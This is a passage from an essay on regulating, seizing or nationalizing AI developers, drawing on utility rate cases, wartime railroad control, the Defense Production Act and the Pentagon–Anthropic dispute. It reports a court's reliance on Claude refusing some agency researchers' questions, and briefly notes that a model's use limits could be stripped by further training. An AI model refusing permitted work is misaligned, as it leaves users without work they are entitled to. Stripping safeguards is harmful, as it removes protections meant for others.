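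The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944) ended that approach. Hope, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, sold West Virginia gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. It claimed a rate base of $66 million, based on what it would cost to reproduce its property. The Federal Power Commission counted only what Hope had actually and legitimately spent, less depreciation and with some allowances, and arrived at $33,712,526. Hope had asked for a return of at least 8%, but the Commission allowed 6.5%, or $2,191,314. Adding $13,495,584 for costs and depreciation brought required revenue to about $15.7 million, and the order cut Hope's revenue by at least $3.6 million a year.

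Justice Douglas wrote that courts should judge a price order by its result rather than its method. Regulators could not base prices on the company's value, because that value depends on the earnings buyers expect under those prices. Investors could claim a return comparable to that on investments of similar risk, and high enough to keep the company's credit sound and attract new capital. The Court doubted that Hope had suffered any injustice, since the company had earned back its owners' investment nearly seven times over.

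After 1944 investors had a reasonably secure claim to a return on money they had spent sensibly, but no claim to what the business might have earned without regulation. They could also lose part of the money they had spent. Pennsylvania, for example, refused to let two companies charge customers for nuclear plants they had planned and cancelled, although the spending had been prudent at the time. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1989 because the amount was small compared with the companies' total capital.

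### Over-investment, padding and holding companies

The formula gives companies a reason to build too much. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson published the classic analysis in 1962. Suppose a utility's capital costs it 6% a year and the commission allows a return of 8%. The utility can buy power from another company for $8 million a year, or build a $100 million plant that depreciates by $2.5 million a year. With capital at 6%, the plant costs $8.5 million in its first year, so buying is cheaper. But the utility passes the cost of purchased power on to its customers and earns nothing on it. If it builds, customers pay $10.5 million that year, and shareholders earn $2 million above the cost of capital.

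In the general model, a company keeps adding capital until the revenue from one more unit falls to r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ), where r is the cost of capital, s is the allowed return, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the limit on profit binds. An unregulated company would stop at r, but a regulated one adds more capital whenever s is greater than r, because it acts as though capital were cheaper than it is. In statistical tests on American power plants, Léon Courville (1974) found this effect and William Boyes (1976) did not. When inflation pushes the cost of capital above the allowed return, the company instead has a reason to build too little.

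Operating costs create a different problem. Customers pay them in full, so a manager who agrees to an expensive supply contract loses little. Commissions can refuse to include wasteful spending in prices, but they have to find it in records that the company keeps. Long gaps between price reviews help somewhat, because the company keeps any savings until the next review.

In the 1920s, holding companies (firms that exist mainly to own shares in other firms) exploited this weakness on a large scale. They sold management, engineering and financial services to the utilities they controlled, sometimes at inflated prices, and state commissions let the utilities pass the charges on to customers. A commission could examine the local utility but not a parent company in another state.

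Holding companies also let people control a lot of property with little money. Suppose a $100 million utility raises three-quarters of its capital from bonds and non-voting shares. Anyone who owns just over half of the remaining $25 million, about $13 million, controls the utility. If a holding company buys those shares and finances itself the same way, an investor needs only about $1.7 million to control both companies. A second holding company on top reduces this to about $0.2 million. By 1932 eight groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity industry. Insull's group collapsed that year, and many small investors lost their savings.

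Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gained control over their new securities and their contracts with their own utilities. The Commission could also limit each group to a single connected system and remove surplus layers of ownership. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up power in 1946, partly because shareholders would keep the value of their holdings, either as sale proceeds or as shares in the separated companies. About 216 holding companies had registered by 1938, and 18 remained twenty years later. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

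Owners of electric utilities lost control but mostly kept the value of their property. Price control for AI would need similar rules on dealings between related companies. If Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder, charged Anthropic an inflated price for computing power, Amazon would gain at the expense of Anthropic's customers.

### Public competitors

Governments also competed with private utilities. Many cities ran their own electricity systems, and in 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power to cities and rural co-operatives. President Roosevelt wanted it to be a "yardstick" by which the public could judge private prices. Its first household rate, in Tupelo, Mississippi, started at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, when the national average was about 5.5 cents. Neighbouring private companies cut their prices.

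Private companies replied that the comparison was unfair because the TVA paid no federal income tax, had cheap government capital, and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. A group of them sued, and in 1939 the Supreme Court held that their franchises gave them no right to be free from lawful competition. One large company sold out to the TVA and local public systems that year.

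Carl Kitchens and Taylor Jaworski (2017) compared household prices in more than 15,000 American markets. They found that publicly owned systems were only slightly cheaper than private ones in 1935 and hardly cheaper at all by 1940. They suggest that the possibility of a change in ownership had kept private prices down. If so, public power worked as a yardstick partly by narrowing the price gap it was meant to reveal. John Kwoka (2005) found that public utilities had lower costs in local distribution and private ones in generation, where scale matters more, so neither form of ownership had a general advantage.

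### Did regulation lower prices?

George Stigler and Claire Friedland found in 1962 that state commissions had made no significant difference to what electricity companies charged. *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, traces the later research. Gregg Jarrell pointed out in 1978 that companies without a state commission were still subject to city franchises, so Stigler and Friedland had compared two kinds of regulation. He found that states with low prices had adopted commissions first, and that their prices then fell more slowly than elsewhere. He concluded that the companies had captured the regulators.

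There may also have been a legitimate reason for slower price cuts. If corrupt city councils threatened to squeeze companies that had already built plants, secure prices might have been needed to persuade anyone to build more. John Neufeld (2008) found that states with more generating capacity per person, and therefore more investment at risk, adopted commissions earlier. Knittel's *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (2006) linked early adoption to capacity shortages and to a low share of homes with electricity, which suggests that households wanted commissions too.

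Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson (2012) tested the two explanations by looking at investment between 1902 and 1937. If commissions had mainly reassured investors, investment should have grown faster under them, but it grew more slowly. Lyon and Wilson read this as support for capture, although their data were limited. None of these studies compares regulated companies with companies free of all regulation, so the effect of price regulation itself remains uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the change from city to state regulation did little for customers and that the companies had good reasons to want it.

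### The formula for an AI company

A hypothetical AI company has $20 billion of chips that last four years. It spends $4 billion a year on electricity, staff and other costs of serving customers, and $6 billion on research and training. A commission allows it a 10% rate of return.

| First year | Power plant ($ million) | AI company ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost | 120 | 4 |
| Research and training | 0 | 6 |
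| Depreciation | 25 | 5 |
| Allowed return | 80 | 2 |
| Required revenue | 225 | 17 |
| Return as a share of revenue | 36% | 12% |
| Depreciation as a share of revenue | 11% | 29% |

The difference grows over the life of the equipment. If equipment lasts n years and loses value evenly, the total return divided by total depreciation is the allowed rate times (n + 1)/2. This ratio is 1.64 for the power plant and 0.25 for the chips. For the chips, customers would repay $20 billion in depreciation and pay only $5 billion in returns.

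The commission's most familiar decision, setting the allowed return, would therefore have little effect on the AI company's prices. Cutting the return from 10% to 8% would save customers $0.4 billion, about 2% of their bills. Assuming that chips last three years instead of four would add $1.7 billion in depreciation, and assuming six years would subtract the same amount. Engineers and accountants would dispute the life of a chip, much as lawyers once disputed fair value. Wisconsin's 1907 law required its commission to set depreciation so that equipment kept up with "the progress of the industry", which in AI would mean very high depreciation charges.

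Better chips might make the old ones uneconomic after two years, with $10 billion still in the rate base. If the commission removed the $10 billion, investors would lose it. If the commission left it in, customers would be paying for obsolete chips and would move to a competitor without them. The formula depends on captive customers. Electric utilities had them because their territories were exclusive, but AI companies do not.

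Research is even harder to classify. The table treats it as an operating cost, so it earns no return and customers pay immediately for every failed experiment. If the commission instead puts research in the rate base and spreads the cost over two years, customers pay $6.9 billion a year from the second year onward instead of $6 billion, and the company has a reason to do more research than it needs. The commission would also have to decide whether a failed training run had been prudent, with much less evidence to rely on than it has for a power plant.

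An AI developer's past research raises the same question as Hope's wells, which is whether costs already recorded as expenses can be added to the rate base. Before 1923 Hope had recorded $12.6 million, mostly drilling costs, as operating expenses. It later asked to include that sum in the rate base, and the Commission refused, reasoning that customers would pay twice. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the Commission was right. An AI developer has a stronger argument than Hope if it ran at a loss during its early research, because investors rather than customers paid for that work. Excluding it would deny them any return on their riskiest investment.

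The 10% return is also doubtful. Under the Hope decision, the return has to match the risk, and investors in frontier AI could reasonably ask for 30%, which would raise the first year's return to $6 billion. Even that may be too low for early backers. If half of such companies fail completely within a year, the survivors must earn 120% for investors to average 10%. Capping only the survivors' returns would change the terms on which people had invested, although Munn & Scott made a similar complaint and lost.

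### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Recent proposals take different parts of the electricity model. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, focus on access. Like Senator Sanders, they start from the public's contribution to training data, but in return they want people to have a right to use the results, as they use public libraries. They point out that the EU's AI Act gives nobody such a right. They also want limits on energy use, so that present demand does not burden later generations. Their warning that rationing is likely rests partly on an extreme estimate of 88 billion requests a second, which assumes that 1.47 billion phones each send 60 requests a second at the same time.

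A right of access resembles a utility's duty to serve, which obliges a company to keep spare capacity. Idle capacity costs more when it wears out quickly. At the rates above, depreciation and return in the first year come to $105 million for an unused $1 billion power plant and $350 million for $1 billion of unused chips. Customers would have to pay for the idle chips or accept queues at busy times.

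An August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security proposes nationalizing failing AI companies, splitting off their computing operations and running those like public electricity or water utilities. Ownership would be local or regional, and regulators would balance charges to customers against the need to raise capital for new infrastructure. Several readers objected that this was a bailout, and one argued that a buyer would take over what was left of any failed company without public money.

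A more serious difficulty is that, by the essay's own account, competition already keeps prices down. The essay describes frontier models as close to interchangeable, with free competitors only months behind. A commission that controls the price of something several companies already sell cheaply has little to do, and could easily end up protecting those companies from new ones.

Reuters columnist Mike Dolan wrote in 2026 that turning AI companies into "quasi-utilities" might no longer be unrealistic. He reported fears that state ownership would deter private capital, politicize the governance of AI and expose taxpayers to losses. Price regulation would largely protect taxpayers, because customers would pay instead. But the fear about private capital fully applies to price regulation, because investors who expect a commission to cap the returns of successful companies will demand better terms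 before they back any. The utilities of 1907 received a monopoly in exchange for regulation, which a government that wants competition in AI cannot offer.

Supporters of regulation could reply that it need not cover the whole industry. Data-centre buildings and power connections last for decades and suit the formula much better than chips or research. For models, a regulator could set a maximum price for several years instead of calculating costs, as Britain did for its telephone company in 1984, and let the company keep whatever it saves. The regulator would have to guess how fast the price of AI would fall without the limit. A limit based on too slow a fall would have no effect, and one based on too fast a fall would lead developers to stop investing.

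A public competitor avoids that guess, because a government that trained and ran its own model would know what the work costs, as the TVA knew the cost of electricity. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) propose AI models that public bodies fund and govern, and argue that even strict utility regulation is no substitute for the experience of building AI. They accept that a public model that cannot compete with private ones risks irrelevance. Rivals replace their models within months, so the government would have to keep paying for new ones, whereas the TVA could sell power from the same dams for decades.

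## Temporary seizure of railroads and steel mills

Price limits and duties to serve leave owners running their own business, but in wartime the American government has sometimes run a business temporarily. It ran the railroads from the end of 1917 until March 1920 and paid their owners a fixed rent. In 1952 President Truman tried to take over the steel mills, and the Supreme Court stopped him.

### How the government came to run the railroads

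Before the United States entered the First World War, Congress gave the president power to seize the railroads in wartime. The army's funding act of 29 August 1916 let him take over any transport system in time of war, through the Secretary of War, and give military traffic priority on it.

After the United States entered World War I in April 1917, a committee of railroad executives tried to coordinate the lines voluntarily. Antitrust law and the ban on pooling limited what competitors could agree to. Each company earned money only from traffic on its own track, so it had little reason to send freight over a rival's emptier line. Government officers marked so many shipments urgent that the label meant little. Loaded cars stood at Atlantic ports waiting for ships, while shippers elsewhere could not get cars.

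President Wilson issued his proclamation on 26 December 1917, and the government took possession of the railroads two days later. He put William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, in charge as Director General of Railroads. Until Congress settled the owners' terms in the Federal Control Act of 21 March 1918, the owners had only the president's promise of fair payment. The Act also gave McAdoo a $500 million working fund and required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of the peace treaty's ratification.

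McAdoo ran the lines as a single system. He pooled freight cars, sent goods by the most convenient route regardless of who owned it, cut passenger trains and closed duplicate ticket offices. Shippers of export goods needed a permit, which they got only if someone could unload the cars at their destination. In May 1918 he removed the railroad presidents from operations and appointed federal managers, many of whom had been officers of the same companies. The presidents kept their corporate posts and looked after the shareholders' interests.

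He could also set rates, which the Interstate Commerce Commission could review only afterwards. He raised freight rates by about a quarter in June 1918, just after granting a large wage increase backdated to January.

### What the owners received

Congress authorised an annual payment to each railroad of up to its average operating income over the three years ending in June 1917. Operating income is revenue minus running costs and ordinary taxes, before interest on debt. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical railroad.

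| $ million | Year to June 1915 | Year to June 1916 | Year to June 1917 | 1918, under federal control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 40 | 48 | 54 | 65 |
| Running costs and taxes | 32 | 35 | 42 | 61 |
| Operating income | 8 | 13 | 12 | 4 |

The average of the first three years is $11 million, so the government pays the company $11 million for 1918 and keeps the $4 million the railroad earned, which leaves the Treasury with a loss of $7 million. If the company owes its bondholders $7 million in interest, it has $4 million left for war taxes and shareholders. It cannot pay a higher dividend than it regularly paid in those three years unless the president approves.

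The period suited the owners fairly well because, although its first year was poor, the next two were among the best the railroads had ever had. The government also promised to return the property in about the same condition as when it took control. A railroad that rejected the president's offer could go to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims.

Owners whose railroads earned little could claim little compensation. The Marion & Rye Valley, a short-line railroad in Virginia, sued for compensation and lost in the Supreme Court in 1926. Justice Brandeis wrote that even if the government had technically taken the railroad, "nothing of value was taken from the company", because federal control had not cost the company any money.

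The formula would pay nothing to a frontier AI developer that lost $3 billion in the first year and $5 billion in the second, then earned $1 billion in the third, because its average is a loss of $2.3 billion. Investors might still value that company at hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress anticipated a smaller version of this problem and let the president pay more when a railroad was undeveloped or its recent record was abnormal. Almost every AI company would fall under that exception, so a government would have to negotiate the rent without the formula, probably using forecasts that the two sides would dispute.

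### Cost and results

Federal control of the railroads cost the Treasury about $1.1 billion over 26 months. The government spent roughly another $500 million guaranteeing the railroads' income for six months after it returned them to their owners.

Critics blamed political management for the railroads' losses. Running costs at the large railroads rose from about $2.8 billion in 1917 to about $4 billion in 1918, while freight traffic grew by only about 3%. McAdoo's defenders replied that wages and coal prices would have risen under any manager and that the government chose to charge shippers less than the service cost. Walker Hines, who succeeded him in January 1919, made this case in *War History of American Railroads* (1928). The Interstate Commerce Commission's later decision supports Hines on rates, because it allowed freight increases of between 25% and 40% within six months of the railroads'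 return to private owners.

The record on moving freight is better. Congestion eased in the spring of 1918 and the armies got their supplies, though better weather helped too. In 1944, with their owners in charge and an antitrust exemption that let them cooperate, the railroads carried about 80% more freight than in 1918. They also had more powerful locomotives and capacity left idle by the Depression, so the comparison does not prove that private management was better. But it suggests that much of the gain in 1918 came from cooperation, which Congress could have permitted without seizing the railroads.

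### The terms of return

McAdoo asked Congress in December 1918 to extend federal control for five years, so that the public could judge it in peacetime. The railroad unions went further. In 1919 their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the railroads with public bonds and lease them to a corporation. Workers, managers and the public would each choose a third of its fifteen directors, and the employees would share any surplus with the government. Congress showed little interest in either plan. Many shippers resented the service they had received, opponents called the Plumb Plan socialist, and the purchase would have added many billions of dollars to a national debt that the war had already greatly increased.

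The owners got their railroads back on 1 March 1920 under the Transportation Act, which Wilson had signed on 28 February. Congress told the Commission to set rates that would give the railroads, as groups, a fair return on the value of their property, initially 5.5% plus up to half a point for improvements. Because a single rate for all the lines between two cities would leave weak railroads poor and strong ones rich, Congress also ordered the government to recapture part of the strong railroads' earnings.

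A railroad worth $100 million that earned $8 million, for example, exceeded a 6% return by $2 million. Half of that excess went into the railroad's own reserve and half went to the Commission, which could lend it to weaker railroads or use it to buy equipment for them.

The Dayton-Goose Creek, a small Texas railroad, sued, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the clause in 1924. Chief Justice Taft wrote that someone who invests in a public service cannot expect "high or speculative dividends". In his view, the owners' risk entitled them only to a fair return, and the railroad held any excess as a trustee and never owned it.

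Recapture failed because it depended on valuing each railroad. In 1929 the Court cancelled an order against the St. Louis & O'Fallon, a short coal line, because the Commission had paid too little attention to current construction costs. A higher valuation raised the 6% threshold and so reduced the excess earnings. By then, railroads had paid only about $10 million, much of it under protest, and the Depression soon eliminated most excess earnings. The Commission recommended repeal, and in 1933 Congress abolished the clause retroactively and refunded the money. A tax on AI companies' profits above some percentage of their capital would face the same problem, since the value of model weights is much harder to establish than the value of track.

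### The telephone and telegraph companies

Wilson also took over the telephone and telegraph lines, under a resolution that Congress passed in July 1918. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, controlled them for one year from 1 August. AT&T's managers kept running its system, and the government agreed to cover the company's interest payments and usual dividend.

Burleson then raised long-distance rates and introduced a charge for installing a telephone. States objected, but the Supreme Court held in 1919 that federal control overrode their limits. The increases outlasted the seizure, so AT&T lost formal control for a year but kept higher prices that it would otherwise have had to request state by state. Telephone users also endured a strike in April 1919 by operators across New England who could not get Burleson to deal with their wage claim.

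### The steel mills

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. A federal board had recommended a pay rise, but the companies would not grant it unless the government let them raise prices. On 8 April, hours before the strike, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer left the company presidents in charge as the government's managers.

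No statute authorised the order, and Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Black reasoned that a president's power to give such an order must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had authorised this one. He considered deciding when the state may take private property to be lawmaking, which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

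Justice Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He argued that a president's power is strongest when he acts with authority from Congress, weakest when he acts against its wishes, and uncertain when it has been silent. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered giving presidents a seizure power when it rewrote labour law in 1947 and decided against it. Congress had also provided other procedures that he did not use, including a court order delaying a strike for 80 days. The union struck after the ruling and settled about seven weeks later, when the government allowed a price increase.

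The ruling left Congress free to authorise seizures, and some older authorisations survive. The 1916 power over transport in wartime is still in the U.S. Code. The 1948 draft law lets the president take over a company's plant and pay for its use if the company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has approved for the armed forces. That provision covers "articles or materials", which a court probably would not read to include access to an AI model. A president who seized a frontier developer citing only a national emergency would be acting without authorisation from Congress, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

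### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Truman could also have requisitioned property under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, but the government's lawyers called the procedure too slow. That power no longer exists. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the Act's seven parts expire in 1953: requisition, wage and price ceilings, the settlement of labour disputes, and control of consumer and property loans.

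The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three remaining parts of the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, such as arranging voluntary agreements with industry. Presidents have recently used Title III a good deal. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports a plan to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output, which oil analysts expected to have little effect on prices.

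Only Title I could force an unwilling AI developer to work for the government. The president must consider the order necessary or appropriate for national defence. To control how a product is distributed across the civilian market, he must also find that the product is scarce and essential, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant hardship in that market.

A priority order could probably give the Pentagon first claim on Claude's computing capacity, but it is much less certain that it could force Anthropic to change Claude. A company must accept such an order "with some exceptions", according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026), which describes new rules for energy suppliers. The Commerce Department's rules for most industrial goods let a supplier refuse if it does not supply the item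 or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are regular terms and that it has never sold a version of Claude without them. The government could reply that a limit on use is not the kind of sales term the rule protects. No court has settled the point, and a company that wrongly refuses an order risks prosecution, since wilful violations are a crime.

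Even if an order succeeded, the owners would keep their company and its income. The Act also protects a supplier from damages if filling a priority order makes it break other contracts.

Most of these powers are temporary, and Congress has let them lapse, most recently in October and November 2025. During that lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*), though they could arguably still place orders under existing ones. Congress later extended the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The Senate's text for a stopgap spending law moves the date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September (White House, *Congressional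 Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

The Act was therefore in force when the Interior Department issued its energy rules at the start of December 2026, but it was due to expire a few days later unless Congress extended it again. According to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to last until 31 March.

A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act for five years and confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That restriction would constrain a president less than it appears to, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

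### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was a willing supplier to the US government before the dispute in which the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company said in 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to win defence contracts worth up to $200 million each.

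The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current models were not reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated their basic rights. The Pentagon describes the disagreement more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying in November that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He also asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers".

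On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Seventeen former security officials later argued that this sequence showed the decision was made first and justified afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

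Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in San Francisco on 27 August, finding that the measures were "unlawful retaliation" for its public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, interprets this to mean that a customer may reject a supplier's terms but may not use unrelated powers to punish the supplier for them.

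The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge read the statute as requiring hostile intent, which the majority did not.

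The court also relied on Anthropic's power to influence the model. The government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the supplied version once it was in use, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, so this part of the reasoning would let the department exclude any of them.

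Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government answered on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December, the request was unresolved and the exclusion was still in effect.

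The government never took possession of any Anthropic property, although Kevin Roose, a technology journalist quoted by Futurism, called the affair an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. The outcome was almost the reverse of the railroad takeover, in which the owners lost control but kept their income. Anthropic kept control but lost a customer, and it has no claim under the Takings Clause for that loss. Investors still valued the company at nearly $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November.

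### Running a seized developer without its staff

If a government seized a frontier developer, it would need people to operate it. Nearly two million railroad workers stayed at their jobs under McAdoo, partly because he raised their pay and partly because there was no other railroad to work for. In 1943 the government took over the coal mines to end a strike, but the miners walked out again while the mines were in federal hands and went back for good only after an agreement that raised their earnings.

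AI researchers have better alternatives than miners had. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within three days to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated him. A government could not force such people to stay, because the Constitution forbids involuntary servitude. It might try conscription, which courts do not treat as servitude, but Congress has been reluctant to use the draft against workers. In 1946 the Senate refused Truman's request for power to draft striking railroad workers.

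How much their departure would matter depends on what the government wanted.

- **Using the existing model.** A small team could keep it running on rented computers, with help from the cloud company's engineers. Faults and security holes would accumulate, but the model might remain useful for months.
- **Removing its limits on use.** Outside specialists could probably do this by training the weights further, as people have done with published models. The result might be less reliable, which is a serious defect in a weapon.
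- **Building the next model.** This needs the people who know which methods failed and why. A government that lost them would fall behind the remaining private developers, who would be hiring them.

Seizure is thus most practical for getting the use of an existing model, but the government needs it least in that case because it could get the same use by contract or, perhaps, by a priority order. Leaving the managers in place, as Truman did, would keep more of the staff but would also leave the government dependent on the people whose refusal had led to the seizure.

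Returning an AI company would be harder than returning a railroad, because its customers could move to a competitor in days and its researchers could follow soon after. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha and stopped it from serving its ordinary customers for more than three years. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owners could claim compensation for the lost value of that trade as well as rent for the building. If a court applied the same principle, the government could seize an AI company for a few months, return it, and still owe much of its price.

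## Permanent nationalization, compensation and public shareholdings

If a government would owe much of a company's price even after a short seizure, it might prefer to buy the company and keep it. Britain and France nationalized whole industries this way. They nearly always paid the owners, but they chose the formula for the price, and owners could not refuse to sell.

### The British telegraphs

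In the 1860s a few private companies ran Britain's inland telegraphs. Newspapers and chambers of commerce complained that the companies charged too much and neglected small towns. Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, proposed that the Post Office buy the telegraphs and initially estimated the cost at about £2.5 million.

Under Britain's Telegraph Act of 1868, the main telegraph companies received twenty times their net profit for the year to 30 June 1868. The United Kingdom Telegraph Company, a newer firm that had spent heavily and earned little, also received compensation for the profits its shareholders had expected. The Treasury raised the money by selling government stock and paid the companies in cash. The Post Office took over the telegraphs early in 1870, with a legal monopoly.

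The telegraph companies alone received about £5.7 million. The railways then claimed compensation too, because most of the wires ran beside their tracks and they had telegraph business of their own. The Post Office also had to build lines to the towns it had promised to serve. By the mid-1870s it had spent more than £10 million, and Scudamore had paid for some of the new lines with savings-bank deposits and other money that Parliament had not voted for them. Traffic grew quickly, but the service seldom earned enough to cover the interest on its debt. The economist William Stanley Jevons, who had supported the purchase, cited it in 1875 as a warning against buying the railways.

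A buyer of Anthropic would face similar bills after paying the shareholders, because about $70 billion of the company's commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure falls due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The telegraph formula, which multiplied profits by twenty, would give Anthropic's owners nothing because the company made no profit. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and would still have lost money without the $94.3 billion that reflected changes in the value of its financing agreements.

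### Coal, railways and electricity

Britain's Labour government bought three large industries within three years of winning the 1945 election. France nationalized its electricity and gas companies in April 1946. Both countries paid in bonds.

| Industry and date of transfer | Who received payment | How the state set the price | Form of payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British coal, January 1947 | Colliery companies | A tribunal estimated the value of the whole industry | Government stock |
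| British railways, January 1948 | Holders of the companies' shares and bonds | Past Stock Exchange prices | 3% stock with a Treasury guarantee |
| British electricity, April 1948 | Investors in about 200 companies | Past Stock Exchange prices | 3% stock with a Treasury guarantee |
| British electricity, April 1948 | About 360 local authorities | Their outstanding debts | The new public owner took over the loan payments |
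| French electricity, 1946 | Shareholders in some 1,400 companies | Mainly past stock-market prices, for listed companies | Bonds paying at least 3%, redeemable over 50 years |

For coal, a tribunal under Lord Greene, a senior judge, valued the collieries at £164.66 million by estimating the yearly income they could sustain and multiplying it by a number of years. Valuation boards then spent years dividing the sum among districts and companies. Because the total was fixed, one company could gain only at another's expense.

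Railway investors received the average price of their securities in early November 1946, just before the government published its bill, or the average for February to July 1945 if that was higher. Investors in the four main companies got a little over £900 million of stock, which paid about £27 million a year, compared with the roughly £38 million a year the companies had received under wartime control. Share prices already reflected doubts about the railways' future, so investors could hardly show a loss of market value, but their income fell by more than a quarter.

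Local authorities did worse, because the state only took over their debts and paid them £5 million to share for disruption. A town that had already paid for its power station therefore got less than one that still owed money on it.

Bondholders also bore the risk of inflation. A holder of £100 of 3% stock received £3 a year in both 1948 and 1958, but prices rose by about half over that decade, so £3 in 1958 bought about what £2 had bought in 1948. French bondholders had some protection because they also shared a supplement drawn from 1% of the industry's sales. They had lost their votes, but their payments still rose a little when the industry grew.

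### The legal price

In the United States, just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Congress can't choose a cheaper formula, because courts decide whether the payment is enough, but it may have some choice about the form of payment. In 1974, in cases over the rescue of bankrupt railroads, the Supreme Court accepted that securities could count towards compensation, as long as the owners could sue for any shortfall.

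When the US government takes property, it need not pay for an increase in market value that its own demand created. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had requisitioned a steam tug during the Second World War, when its need for tugs had driven up their price. It offered the owner $9,000, a lower court awarded $15,500, and the Supreme Court overturned the award on this ground. If the Pentagon's sudden wartime need for AI doubled the price of a developer, the owners could not claim the increase. They could still claim what ordinary customers and investors would have paid without the emergency, which for a company like Anthropic is nearly all of its value. Courts also generally disregard a fall in price caused by the plan to take the property.

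When the state limits an owner's control without taking title, courts consider investors' expectations, one of the factors in *Penn Central*. An investor who bought into OpenAI after May 2023, when Sam Altman asked Congress to license companies like his, would struggle to argue that regulation was unexpected. But the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying property after a restriction exists does not by itself defeat a takings claim.

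European states have more freedom to decide how much compensation to pay. Britain nationalized shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing in 1977 and valued unlisted companies at what their shares would have fetched on the Stock Exchange between September 1973 and February 1974. Owners complained that this ignored more than three years of growth and inflation. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them. It held that compensation must be reasonably related to the property's value, but that economic reform or social justice can justify paying less than the full market price, and it left that judgment largely to the national legislature.

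The Court said that the general principles of international law, which are stricter about compensation, protect foreign owners but not a state's own nationals. France could therefore rely on this ruling if it bought Mistral, its best-known AI developer, but Britain would find it harder to do so if it bought DeepMind, Google's London laboratory.

### Model weights on their own

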